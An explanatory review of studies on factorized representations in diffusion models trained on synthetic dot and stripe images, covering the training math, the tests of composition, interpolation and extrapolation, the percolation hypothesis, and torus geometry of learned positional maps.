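# Factorized representations, interpolation and extrapolation in diffusion models trained on simple parametric images

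## What the experiments test, and what was believed before 2024

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Large models that generate pictures from written descriptions can combine things that rarely appear together in photographs, such as an astronaut riding a horse on the moon. It is hard to tell whether such a picture is a new combination or a reworking of something in the training data, because nobody knows everything that a web-sized image collection contains.

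Some researchers avoid the problem by generating their training images from a formula. For example, each image might show one blurred dot on a blank canvas, where two numbers, the dot's horizontal and vertical positions, determine every pixel. A number or category that determines part of an image is a *factor*. The researchers give the factor values to the model as its *condition*, the instruction for what to draw. Because they know the values behind every training image, they can leave out chosen values or combinations (the *held-out region*) and then measure whether the model draws them correctly. They can also inspect the network's internal activity for a *factorized representation*, which encodes each factor independently of the others. Much of the older literature calls this disentanglement. A *coupled representation* encodes the factors jointly, so researchers cannot read or change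 one without the other.

The first dot experiments appeared in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (Liang, Fiete and Liu, 2024). Later that year, the same MIT group presented a larger study at NeurIPS, *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which kept the dots and added a second kind of image.

### How a conditional diffusion model works

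The usual recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training starts by spoiling images. The program takes a training image $x_0$, picks a timestep $t$ at random between 1 and some maximum $T$, and draws a noise image $\epsilon$ of the same size, each pixel an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. It then mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

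The researcher sets the schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ in advance. It falls from nearly 1 at the first timestep to nearly 0 at the last, so $x_1$ is a slightly noisy copy of the image and $x_T$ is almost pure noise.

The network receives the noisy image $x_t$, the timestep $t$ and the condition $c$, and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ of the noise that went in ($\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights). The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, timesteps and noise draws:

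$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower this number. Apart from the condition, this is the loss given in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021). Liang and colleagues print the clean image $x_0$ in place of $x_t$ in their appendix, apparently by mistake, since a clean image contains no noise to estimate.

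What would a perfect network output? According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the estimate that minimises the squared error is the average of all the noise images that could lie behind the noisy picture. With photographs that average covers many possible scenes. In the dot experiments the condition fixes the image completely, so only one noise image is possible, and rearranging the mixing formula gives it:

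$$\epsilon = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0(c)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The only hard part of this expression is $x_0(c)$, the picture that belongs to the condition. At low noise, the network can largely copy that picture from $x_t$, where the dot is still visible. At high noise, the dot is no longer visible, so the network must place it using only the two numbers in the condition. Training a conditional diffusion model on dots therefore mostly tests how a network maps a few numbers to a picture.

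The loss has no term for conditions that never occur in training, so two networks with the same training loss can generate quite different images for a held-out position. Experiments are needed because the result depends on the architecture and the course of training.

Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure noise $x_T$, keeps the condition fixed, and repeats one update from $t=T$ down to $t=1$:

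$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z,\qquad b_t=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's noise estimate, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, and $b_t$ sets how much of it the program subtracts. The number $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the signal's variance that remains after step $t$, and the product of the $\alpha$'s up to $t$ is $\bar\alpha_t$. The term $z$ is a small amount of fresh noise, which the last step omits. Each update removes a little of the estimated noise, and the dot gradually appears.

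The network that does the estimating is either a U-Net or a transformer denoiser. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. A transformer denoiser cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and repeatedly updates every vector with a weighted mix of the others.

Liang and colleagues used a U-Net with three shrinking and three enlarging blocks, conditioned on the dot's x- and y-positions. They turned the timestep and the two positions into three vectors of equal length by a fixed formula, with no learned layer, then joined the vectors end to end and supplied the result to every block. The two coordinates therefore reach the network already separated, in a form that preserves their continuity. If a factorized representation appears further inside, the network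 has kept a separation that was present in its input and did not have to learn from pixels alone that a dot has two coordinates.

### Bumps and crossed stripes

A *bump* is an image of one blurred dot centred at $(\mu_x,\mu_y)$. Its formula combines two bell curves. The first runs across the columns:

$$g_x = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu_x)^2}{4\sigma_x^2}\right)$$

The second, $g_y$, runs down the rows and has the same form, with $y$, $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$. The brightness of the pixel at $(x,y)$ is

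$$v^{\text{bump}}(x,y) = 255\,(1 - g_x\,g_y)$$

on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which makes the bump a dark dot on a white ground. Liang and colleagues call $\sigma$ the standard deviation, but the usual formula for a Gaussian has $2\sigma^2$ in the denominator and theirs has $4\sigma^2$, so the dot is wider than the label suggests: $\sigma=1.0$ corresponds to an ordinary standard deviation of about 1.41 pixels. With that setting the brightness is 0 at the centre, about 56 one pixel away, 161 at two pixels and 250 at four, where the dot has all but faded into the background.

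The second kind of image shows *crossed stripes*, one blurred vertical and one blurred horizontal line added together. The papers call it "sum of stripes", or SOS:

$$v^{\text{SOS}}(x,y) = 255\left[1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_x + g_y)\right]$$

The crossed-stripes image is black where the lines cross and mid-grey along the arms. Both formulas combine a bell curve in $x$ with one in $y$; the bump is their product and the crossed stripes are their sum. Changing $\mu_x$ in a crossed-stripes image therefore moves the vertical line sideways without affecting the horizontal line's contribution. A bump has no separate parts for the two coordinates, because every dark pixel depends on both. Some experiments also use a plain *stripe*, a single line that shows only one coordinate.

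The standard dataset consists of 32 by 32 pixel greyscale images with a spread $\sigma$ of 1.0 in both directions. The centres lie 0.1 pixel apart, which gives 320 positions along each axis and 102,400 images. Neighbouring images have less in common when the spacing is larger and more when the spread is larger. A larger spacing also gives fewer images, with only 1,024 at a spacing of 1.0. At the standard settings, neighbouring images are almost identical, so a real test requires leaving a whole region of positions out of the training set. If positions were left out at random, each would still have a near-copy in the training set.

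To score a model, Liang and colleagues had it generate 1,024 images, one for each position on a 32 by 32 grid. They took the darkest pixel in each image as the centre of the bump, or used the centroid of the whole image if it had no bump or several. An image counts as correct when both coordinates are less than one pixel off. Random placement would pass about once in 256 attempts, so a high score is unlikely to be luck. It could still come from recall, depending on what the researchers removed from the training data.

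### Three held-out regions on one grid

The 1,024 whole-number positions on a 32 by 32 canvas form a grid of cells, where x is the column and y is the row. Each test below leaves a different block of cells out of training, then has the model generate an image for a position inside that block.

| Test | Cells removed | What training still contains | Example request | Closest trained cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
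| Composition, in the middle | columns 13–18 in rows 13–18 (36 cells) | every column and every row | (15, 15) | (12, 15), 3 pixels off |
| Composition, in a corner | columns 25–32 in rows 25–32 (64 cells) | every column and every row | (30, 30) | (24, 30), 6 pixels off |
| Interpolation, gap of six columns | columns 13–18 in all rows (192 cells) | columns on both sides of the gap | (15, 15) | (12, 15), 3 pixels off |
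| Extrapolation | columns 25–32 in all rows (256 cells) | columns 1–24 only | (30, 15) | (24, 15), 6 pixels off |

*Composition* means drawing a combination of factor values that appeared separately in training but never together. Liang and colleagues define it as producing (a, d) and (c, b) after training on (a, b) and (c, d). *Interpolation* means drawing an unseen value of one factor between trained values. Their example is x = 16 after training at 15 and 17, which are two pixels apart. *Extrapolation* means drawing a value outside the trained range.

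The table lists the request for (15, 15) twice, with the same closest trained cell each time. In the composition test, column 15 appears in training with other rows, so a model that encodes x and y separately has enough information to produce the image. In the interpolation test, no training image has a dot in column 15. Factorization alone is then not enough, and a model can pass only if it treats x as a continuous quantity.

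A hole in the middle of the grid is also a weaker test of composition than a missing corner. Trained images surround the hole, so a coupled model might fill it by smoothly blending neighbouring images, without separating x from y. The corner has trained cells on only two sides, which leaves fewer neighbouring images to blend.

The last column of the table gives the *nearest-value baseline*, a rule that returns the closest trained value for every request. A model has to beat this rule to show more than recall. When training positions lie 0.1 pixel apart and an error of just under one pixel counts as correct, the baseline is always correct on gaps narrower than about two pixels. A claim that a model interpolates therefore means little unless it states the width of the gap.

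### Why factorization would save data

Factorized representations are of interest because they could reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose an image depends on $K$ independent factors with $N$ possible values each. A learner that treats every combination as a separate item needs examples of about $N^K$ combinations. A learner that treats the factors one at a time needs about $KN$ examples, one for each value of each factor. With $K=2$ coordinates and $N=32$ positions along each, these numbers are 1,024 and 64. A third factor with 32 values, such as size, would raise them to 32,768 and 96.

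If the factors are independent, their joint distribution is a product, $P(x_1,\dots,x_K)=P(x_1)\cdots P(x_K)$, and a learner can estimate each term separately. Liang and colleagues point out that brains seem to exploit this, since primates encode location and heading in separate groups of cells.

Liang and colleagues present the count as hypothetical. It gives the amount a learner must store once it treats the factors as independent, but doesn't explain how a network would learn that they are. Thirty-two bumps along the diagonal of the grid would cover every column and every row once, with fewer images than the 64 in the formula, but they would also be consistent with x always equaling y. Some images must therefore have different x and y values. Later studies measured how many combined examples real models need.

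### Divided findings, 2018 to 2022

Researchers accepted the arithmetic but disagreed about whether networks with factorized representations actually handle new combinations better. Almost all the evidence came from older kinds of model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a few numbers, its latent variables, and rebuilds the image from them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

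Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, borrowed the method of hand-built stimuli from cognitive psychology. They trained unconditional GANs and VAEs on coloured dots, scenes of simple solid objects, triples of handwritten digits, and "pies", coloured discs that vary in size, position and share of red. They then drew samples and counted what appeared in them.

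The pies allow about 2,000 combinations. After training on 10 or 20 of them, the models reproduced those and almost nothing else. With more combinations in the training set, a growing share of the output was new, and Zhao and colleagues put the number needed for substantial novelty at around 100. The GAN's curve barely changed when they varied the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters, and did not change when they halved or doubled the number of training images. The pies have only 28 factor values in all (five sizes, nine positions on each axis, five shares of red), so 100 is much closer to the factorized count (28) than to the coupled one (about 2,000). This comparison somewhat overstates the models' ability, because although they produced many new combinations, nobody tested whether they could produce a particular one on request.

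The same study contains an early hint about how models handle gaps in the training data. When the training pies were either 30% or 40% red, the models mostly produced pies near 35%, which never occurred in training. With training pies at 30% and 90%, the outputs stayed in two separate groups. The 35% pies are errors by the standard of the training data, so this is blurring between nearby values more than an ability to generate intermediate ones, though both may well have the same cause. Zhao and colleagues also found that the output along one factor barely changed when they varied the spread of the others. A factorized model would behave this way, but they did not examine the internal representations, so the result does not establish whether those were factorized.

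In 2019, one team reported that a VAE could reconstruct digits in held-out styles, such as a thick 7, and attributed this to its disentangled latent variables. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero, Ludwig and colleagues objected that the team had never varied the degree of disentanglement, so a VAE with entangled latent variables might have done just as well. They compared different degrees of disentanglement using three classes of VAE and two datasets: dSprites, which contains flat white figures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position, and 3D Shapes, which contains coloured solids in a coloured room.

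Their tests had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, they divided each dSprites factor into three bins and left one of the 243 resulting combinations out of the training data, such as small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner. In the middle level, they left out all images with a square in the right half, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. In the hardest, they left out all images with any shape in the right half. The first two levels test composition and the third tests extrapolation.

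All the models passed the easiest level and failed the other two. The degree of disentanglement affected only how they failed. When reconstructing a square on the right, coupled models tended to produce a shapeless blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. Montero and colleagues concluded that the models were generalising by overall similarity between images, whatever the structure of their latent variables.

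They then removed the encoder, the half of the VAE that takes in images, and gave the true factor values directly to the decoder, the half that generates images. This "ground-truth decoder" received a perfectly factorized input but still failed to produce the missing combinations. It is the closest precursor to a conditional diffusion model in this literature, since both turn factor values into images, and its failure gave reason to expect that diffusion models would have trouble too.

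In a last experiment, Montero and colleagues gave a model two images and an instruction to change one factor of the first to match the second, which cannot be done without handling factors separately. The model learned highly disentangled latent variables without any extra pressure to do so. Its test error, as a negative log-likelihood (lower is better), was about 14 at the easiest level, 346 at the middle one and 19,139 for extrapolation. They left open whether disentanglement is necessary but insufficient without some mechanism for binding the parts together, or unnecessary when the training data is rich enough.

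Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, studied models that predict factor values from images instead of generating images. They tested 17 approaches and more than 2,000 trained models on four datasets, using about 30% of the images for training, and defined the three tests systematically. The composition split removes a corner of the space of factor values from the training data. The interpolation split removes values at regular intervals along each factor, and the extrapolation split removes all values above a threshold.

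Accuracy fell on all three splits, and it fell most on photographs of real objects on a robot arm. On the more regular 3D Shapes images, the models partly succeeded at composition and interpolation but not at extrapolation. When a factor lay outside the trained range, the models predicted a value inside it, closer to the training average. They mostly got the other factors in the same image right. For example, they could usually still infer an object's position when its size was unfamiliar.

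Schott and colleagues found mixed evidence for the value of factorization. Among the models built for disentanglement, a higher disentanglement score went with better accuracy (a correlation of 0.63), but as a group these models did worse than ordinary supervised networks. When the researchers supplied a perfectly disentangled code for the test images, a simple readout generalised almost without error. This is compatible with the ground-truth decoder result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two tasks differ. A perfect code for an unseen image already identifies the unfamiliar value, which is the difficult step, so the readout only has to relabel it, whereas the decoder had to turn correct factor values into pixels it had never produced together.

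The most negative result came from Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*. They trained VAEs without labels on a random tenth of the images, froze them, fitted simple linear readouts, sometimes with only 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, and tested the readouts on new combinations. Combinations are the bottleneck because they far outnumber the individual factor values. In the larger of the two datasets, seven factors with 100 values in total yield 1,036,800 images.

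More pressure towards disentanglement produced worse generalization, and in most cases no pressure at all worked best. Standard disentanglement scores did not predict success. The layers just before or after the latent variables often worked better than the latent variables. Autoencoders that encoded the image as a short message of discrete symbols, a method known as emergent language, generalized best. The VAE result is confounded, however, because the setting that increases disentanglement also limits how much information the latent variables can carry. Montero and colleagues had already found that it degraded reconstructions of familiar images. Some of the harm that Xu and colleagues measured may therefore come from lost information and have little to do with factorization.

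By the end of 2022, the negative studies were the more careful ones because they varied the degree of disentanglement, which the favourable studies had seldom done. They still did not establish a general rule. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) were still asking whether the errors came from encoders that misplace new combinations or from decoders that fail to draw them. Later papers treat the link between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as unsettled. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls it a topic of debate, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) finds it unclear.

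Few studies in this debate had used diffusion models. Okawa and colleagues tested small ones on new combinations in 2023 but did not examine their representations. Liang and colleagues argued that the debate remained unresolved partly because the older image sets mix categories such as shape with continuous quantities such as position, which makes it difficult to say anything about a network's internal code beyond a single disentanglement score. A bump has only two factors, both continuous, so researchers can work out in advance what shape the network's code should take.

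## 2024: how an ordered map of positions forms during training

In the workshop study of February 2024, Liang and colleagues tracked how the U-Net learned to position a bump in an image. They trained it for 320,000 steps, and every 6,400 steps they generated images and recorded the network's internal activity. In the main runs they withheld no region of positions from training, so the results describe how a network learns the positions it trains on.

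### Measuring the images and the activity

At each checkpoint, the model generated 500 images for positions drawn at random from its training set. A program separated dark pixels from light ones in each image and took the middle of the dark patch as the centre of the bump. Accuracy is the share of images that pass the one-pixel test.

To measure the network's internal activity, Liang and colleagues recorded the output of one intermediate layer. They avoided the bottleneck, the narrowest point of the U-Net, because it carried little signal in most runs. The direct connections probably let information bypass it. They then reduced the activity for each image to three numbers with UMAP, which puts images with similar activity close together. If the network has an orderly internal map of positions, the 500 points should form a sheet on which one direction corresponds to x and another to y.

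To put a number on this, they fitted a straight-line formula that predicts $\mu_x$ from the three UMAP numbers, and another for $\mu_y$. The quality of each fit is its R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\mu_i - \hat\mu_i)^2}{\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the requested coordinate, $\hat\mu_i$ the predicted one and $\bar\mu$ the average. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average. The study reports the mean of the two values. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than overall shape, so a perfectly ordered sheet that curls up in the three-dimensional picture can score well below 1.

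### Three phases

Every model that learned the task went through the same three phases. In phase A, early in training, the points form a cloud with no particular structure, and the images have no bump, several bumps, or a single bump in the wrong place. In phase B, the points form a sheet, or something close to one, but positions are jumbled across it. The model now nearly always draws exactly one bump, usually in the wrong place, and its distance from the correct position shrinks as training continues. In phase C, the sheet is ordered, with neighbouring positions next to each other, and the bumps appear at the positions given in the condition.

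The network learns what a training image looks like before it learns which image belongs to which condition. This order makes sense given the loss, because every training image contains one dot on a white background and so helps the network learn the dot's shape, while only a small share of the images help it learn any particular position.

Accuracy and R-squared rose together across the runs, and Liang and colleagues concluded that a good internal representation is essential to good images. The correlation is real but hard to interpret, because the layer they recorded also processes the half-finished image, in which a bump may already be visible. Suppose the model is asked for a bump at (10, 10) and draws it at (20, 14). Activity that reflects the drawn bump will lie near (20, 14) on the sheet, but the analysis will label it (10, 10). A sheet that is well ordered by drawn position would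 then look jumbled when labelled by requested position, and its R-squared would be low. In phase B, the network might therefore have a good map of the canvas but still match requested positions to the wrong places on it. Comparing the activity with where each bump was drawn would settle this, but Liang and colleagues compared it only with the requested position.

### Closer spacing, faster learning

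Liang and colleagues trained models on sets of images with centres spaced from 0.1 to 1.0 pixel apart, keeping the spread at 1.0 and the number of training steps the same. An ordered sheet appeared sooner when the centres were closer together. The sparsest set had a hundredth as many images as the densest, so each image was used a hundred times as often. This repetition did not make up for the missing variety in the same number of steps, although models trained on sparse sets could still learn an accurate map with enough training.

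Closer spacing changes two things at once. The network sees more distinct positions, and neighbouring images have more in common. The second effect is easy to calculate. Count darkness as positive, multiply two bumps pixel by pixel, add up the products, and divide by the same sum for a bump multiplied by itself. For two bumps of spread $s$ whose centres lie a distance $d$ apart, the bump formula gives

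$$\text{overlap} = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{8s^2}\right)$$

With $s=1$, this normalized inner product is 0.999 for bumps 0.1 pixels apart, 0.88 at one pixel and 0.011 at six pixels, where the bumps barely overlap.

Liang and colleagues use a different measure, $\exp(-d^2/16s^2)$, which is the square root of this one. It is 0.94 for bumps one pixel apart and 0.105 for bumps six pixels apart, so the two measures nearly agree for close neighbours but differ almost tenfold at six pixels. The square-root version gives each bump's darkness halfway between the two centres, as a fraction of its darkness at its own centre. Both formulas treat the canvas as continuous, so very narrow bumps on real pixels deviate from them somewhat.

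Both formulas depend only on the ratio $d/s$, so doubling the width of the bumps has exactly the same effect on the overlap between neighbours as halving the spacing. If closely spaced data were easy to learn because of this overlap, wider bumps should help just as much.

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues varied the spread from 0.1 to 1.0 at spacings of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and found no strong relation between spread and either final performance or speed of learning. They suggest that a wider spread changes the data only modestly, because the number of overlapping neighbours grows at most in proportion to the spread, while the number of images grows with the square of the density. But the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the spread only along a line; on a two-dimensional grid, the number within a given overlap also grows with the square of the spread. A simpler explanation is that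 the number of distinct positions mattered, rather than the overlap between their images, at least when every grid position was present.

This null result is weaker than it looks, however, because the researchers trained three models per setting from different random starts and kept only the most accurate. They mention that at some spreads, some starts never led to an ordered sheet, and that this happened more often at wide spacings. If models trained on narrow bumps fail more often, keeping the best of three runs would hide much of the difference.

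### Unequal spacing and coupled learning

Liang and colleagues used the spacing result to test for factorization. They built a dataset with centres 0.1 pixels apart horizontally and 1.0 pixel apart vertically, and a less uneven one with spacings of 0.1 and 0.5. They reasoned that a network that learns the coordinates independently should learn the finely spaced x faster than y.

The models did not behave this way, even with ample training. Accuracy was generally higher for y, the coarsely spaced coordinate. The R-squared values for x and y rose and fell together, and the imbalance made the models worse overall. Liang and colleagues inferred that the network learns the two coordinates jointly, and suggested that its representation might also be coupled. In the abstract on the conference website, they wrote more strongly that plain diffusion models "cannot learn efficient representations" that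 split the task into separate one-dimensional ones.

There are several reasons to doubt the stronger version. The first dataset has 10,240 images, covering 320 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones, so each value of y appears in 320 images and each value of x in only 32. Horizontal positions are more finely graded, while each vertical position has ten times as many examples and fewer other positions it could be confused with. It isn't obvious which coordinate a factorized learner should master first, so learning y before x doesn't count against factorization.

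The R-squared values for x and y may match partly because of the method. Both regressions use the same three UMAP coordinates, which summarise all the activity at once. If the network represents x poorly, this affects which images UMAP places near each other and can worsen the fit for y too.

The bump's shape also links the learning of its two coordinates. If the network places a bump six pixels off in both directions, moving it to the correct column reduces the squared error by only about 1%, because the drawn bump and the target still barely overlap. If the row is already correct, the same move eliminates the error. Correcting x therefore reduces the loss very little until y is nearly right, and vice versa, so even a fully factorized network would tend to learn a bump's coordinates at linked rates. Crossed stripes lack this property, but the workshop study used only bumps.

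Even when the learning of x and y is coupled, the model can thus end up encoding them separately, and the group's next paper reported that the trained network mostly does. Liang's MIT thesis, *Factorization and Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models* (September 2024), still reports that the density of the data affects how fast the model learns overall but does not make it learn the independent factors at different rates.

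### The percolation hypothesis

The NeurIPS paper later that year offered an explanation of when the ordered map forms. It draws on percolation theory, a subject from physics that studies how long-range connections appear in random systems. In a simple example, each cell of a very large square grid is filled at random with some probability, and filled cells that share an edge belong to the same cluster. When few cells are filled, all the clusters are small. Once about 59% are filled, one cluster suddenly extends across the whole grid. On a small grid, this change is gradual. If cells that touch at a corner also count as connected, the threshold drops to about 41%, and it falls further as more distant cells count as neighbours.

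Liang and colleagues treated each bump in the training set as a disc and counted two discs as connected if their overlap exceeded a chosen cutoff. They hypothesized that a network needs one large connected cluster of training images before it can form a faithful map. Within such a cluster, a chain of overlapping discs links any two positions, so the images contain information about how all the positions relate. If the data forms separate clusters, the images don't show where one cluster lies relative to another.

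They first ran a simulation without a neural network. They randomly picked a fraction $\lambda$ of the 1,024 whole-number positions and measured the largest connected cluster, averaging over five random draws. They repeated this for several bump widths, using their square-root measure of overlap and a cutoff of 0.005.

Then they trained diffusion models on fractions of the same 1,024 positions. Each larger training set contained all of the smaller ones, and every bump width used the same positions, so at a given fraction the datasets differed only in bump width. Models with fewer images trained for more passes over the data, which kept the total number of batches equal. This design is better than the workshop comparison of widths because it tests sparse data, where the data may not be connected.

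Models generally did worse with narrower bumps, given the same number of images, as the hypothesis predicts. Liang and colleagues concluded that a meaningful representation is harder to learn when samples are less similar. They suggested that percolation could explain why a model's abilities appear suddenly beyond a certain amount of data.

### How well the hypothesis holds up

Liang and colleagues tried several cutoffs and displayed the one that best matched their experiments, 0.005, so this value was not an independent prediction. They took the low value as a sign that the model is sensitive to slight overlaps, but this assumes that the percolation account is correct.

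The cutoff is generous. By the formula, an overlap of 0.005 means that halfway between the two centres each bump has faded to 0.5% of its full darkness, about one grey level out of 255. For $s=1$ this happens when the centres are 9.2 pixels apart, more than a quarter of the canvas width. The table gives the corresponding distances for other spreads and the approximate share of positions at which a very large grid would connect.

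| Spread $s$ | Greatest distance that counts as connected | Neighbours within that distance | Share of positions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 pixels | none | never connects |
| 0.3 | 2.8 pixels | 20 | about 20% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 pixels | 68 | about 6% |
| 1.0 | 9.2 pixels | 260 | about 2% |

In one of their appendix simulations, Liang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.05, which lowers the number of neighbours at $s=0.3$ from 20 to 12 and raises the share needed from about 20% to about 29%. When the cutoff can be chosen this freely, a rough match between simulation and experiment is weak evidence for the mechanism.

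Liang and colleagues also report high variance in experimental accuracy, especially at spreads of 0.3 and 0.5, and attribute part of it to the gradual transition on a small grid. But connectedness cannot explain a fall in accuracy as the training set grows. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so adding images cannot break up a cluster that already spans the canvas. They therefore also attribute part of the variance to unstable training, and propose that small clusters might make the representation more sensitive to chance fluctuations. That would make the results consistent with some of the hypothesis, but they did not test it separately.

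The narrowest bumps are the most serious difficulty. At $s=0.1$, a bump on a whole-number position is a single dark pixel, and in the simulation these bumps never connect, even with all 1,024 present. Yet the models learned them when training included 80% or 90% of the positions. Liang and colleagues offer the partial explanation that the noise added during training smears the dot and so increases its effective width, and they point to a generated dot that is visibly wider than the original. But the standard training noise is independent at every pixel, so it hides a dark pixel without spreading it to its neighbours. The extra width could just as well come from the network. A U-Net that shrinks and re-enlarges images may blur fine detail, and a network that cannot determine the exact position will reduce its squared error by drawing an average over the possible positions.

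Memorisation could also explain the result. The accuracy score covers every grid position, including those the model trained on, so a network that had only memorised its training images would score 80% when trained on 80% of positions and 90% when trained on 90%. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) later presented a percolation model of training data in which neighbouring points are connected if they require the same behaviour from the network, and a point with no connections can only be memorised. If the single-pixel dots are such isolated points, they would not contradict a percolation account, but accuracy would no longer show whether a map had formed. Separate scores for trained and untrained positions would have distinguished memorisation from a learned map.

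The models could also learn the order of positions from the condition, which the hypothesis leaves out. The condition gives nearby positions similar codes, however narrow the dots are, so a network can learn from it alone that column 15 lies between columns 14 and 16, even when the images don't overlap. Replacing the coordinates with arbitrary labels would have tested the hypothesis more fairly, because pixel overlap would then have been the main clue to the layout of the positions.

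Even the general advantage of wide bumps may have another cause. Squared darkness, summed over all pixels, is about 6.3 times as large for a bump with $s=1$ as for a single dark pixel. Narrow dots contribute less to the loss and disappear sooner under noise, so they would be harder to learn even if overlap played no role. The most informative comparison is between spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, which have almost the same total darkness but differ sharply in overlap. But the runs at 0.3 were among the most erratic.

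Both 2024 studies suggest that a denser set of positions helps an ordered map form. The percolation paper adds some evidence that overlap matters when data is sparse. This is compatible with the workshop study's null result, because wider bumps may not help once the positions are well connected. It remains a conjecture that the map appears at a threshold and that connected clusters determine that threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still uses the general idea, describing new capabilities as appearing when enough learned regularities join into one connected component.

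## 2024: how the trained network represents the two coordinates

An ordered sheet of activity shows that the network has a map of positions, but not whether that map is factorized or coupled, since both kinds can be flat sheets. For the NeurIPS paper, Liang and colleagues altered the images so that the two kinds of map would have different shapes, then tested which shape the trained network's map had.

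### From a sheet to a torus

If a network stores x along one direction of its activity and y along a perpendicular direction, the activity for all positions fills a flat rectangle. A network that stores position as a single two-dimensional quantity, with no special role for rows and columns, can produce the same rectangle.

Liang and colleagues removed this ambiguity by joining opposite edges of the canvas, so that a bump moving off the right edge reappears on the left, and one moving off the bottom reappears at the top. Column 32 is then next to column 1. Each coordinate runs around a circle, and together the positions form a torus. In the formulas below, x and y are angles, and $2\pi$ is the full width or height of the canvas.

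The ordinary torus is the surface of a doughnut in three dimensions:

$$\big((R+r\cos y)\cos x,\;\;(R+r\cos y)\sin x,\;\;r\sin y\big)$$

Here $R$ is the distance from the centre of the hole to the middle of the tube, and $r$ is the radius of the tube. When x changes, the point moves round a circle of radius $R+r\cos y$. The size of this circle depends on y, so the representation is coupled. With $R=2$ and $r=1$, the same step in x covers three times as much distance on the outer rim as on the inner one.

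Four dimensions leave room for each circle to have a plane of its own:

$$(\cos x,\;\sin x,\;\cos y,\;\sin y)$$

This shape is the Clifford torus. The squared distance between two of its points is $4\sin^2(\Delta x/2)+4\sin^2(\Delta y/2)$, with one term for each coordinate, so a step in x covers the same distance whatever the value of y. According to *Torus embeddings* (2026), the shape maps without distortion onto a flat square whose opposite edges are joined. The same four numbers appear in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) as one possible code in networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

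The tests that distinguish the two shapes come from Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*. They trained a 100-unit recurrent network to remember the orientations of two lines shown one after the other. Orientation is already circular, because a line looks the same after half a turn. The network's memory of the two lines resembled a Clifford torus.

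### Confirming that there is a torus

Liang and colleagues first used persistent homology to confirm that the activity formed a torus. This method places a small ball around every data point and lets the balls grow. As the balls merge, they form clusters, then loops, and may enclose a cavity. Real features last over a wide range of ball sizes, while accidental ones vanish quickly. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops (one for each circle) and one enclosed cavity, whereas a flat sheet is one piece with no loops or cavity.

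The activity of the trained network had the features of a torus. This does not show whether the representation is factorized, because an ordinary torus and a Clifford torus share those features, as Cueva and colleagues had pointed out. Even the raw images of a bump on a wrapped canvas form a torus if each pixel is treated as a dimension.

### Counting dimensions

The two tori do differ in the number of dimensions they need. To count them, Liang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The variance along the $i$-th direction is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The participation ratio turns the list of eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

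$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If $n$ directions have equal variance $\lambda$ and the rest have none, the ratio is $(n\lambda)^2/(n\lambda^2)=n$. On a Clifford torus, each of the four numbers has variance ½, so the ratio is $2^2/(4\times\tfrac14)=4$. For an ordinary torus, the ratio cannot exceed 3, and it is 2.4 when $R=2$ and $r=1$.

At the other extreme, a network could give each of the 32 values of x and 32 values of y its own direction, orthogonal to all the others. The analysis subtracts the average activity, which removes one direction from each group of 32. That leaves 31 equal eigenvalues per coordinate and a participation ratio of 62.

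The network's ratio first rose during training, then fell, and settled at about 7 after 200 passes through the data. Meanwhile, the four largest components stood out more clearly from the rest. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign of a four-dimensional torus. A ratio of 7 is much closer to 4 than to 62. If x and y have separate codes of equal strength, a ratio of 7 means 3.5 effective dimensions for each coordinate, whereas a circle needs two.

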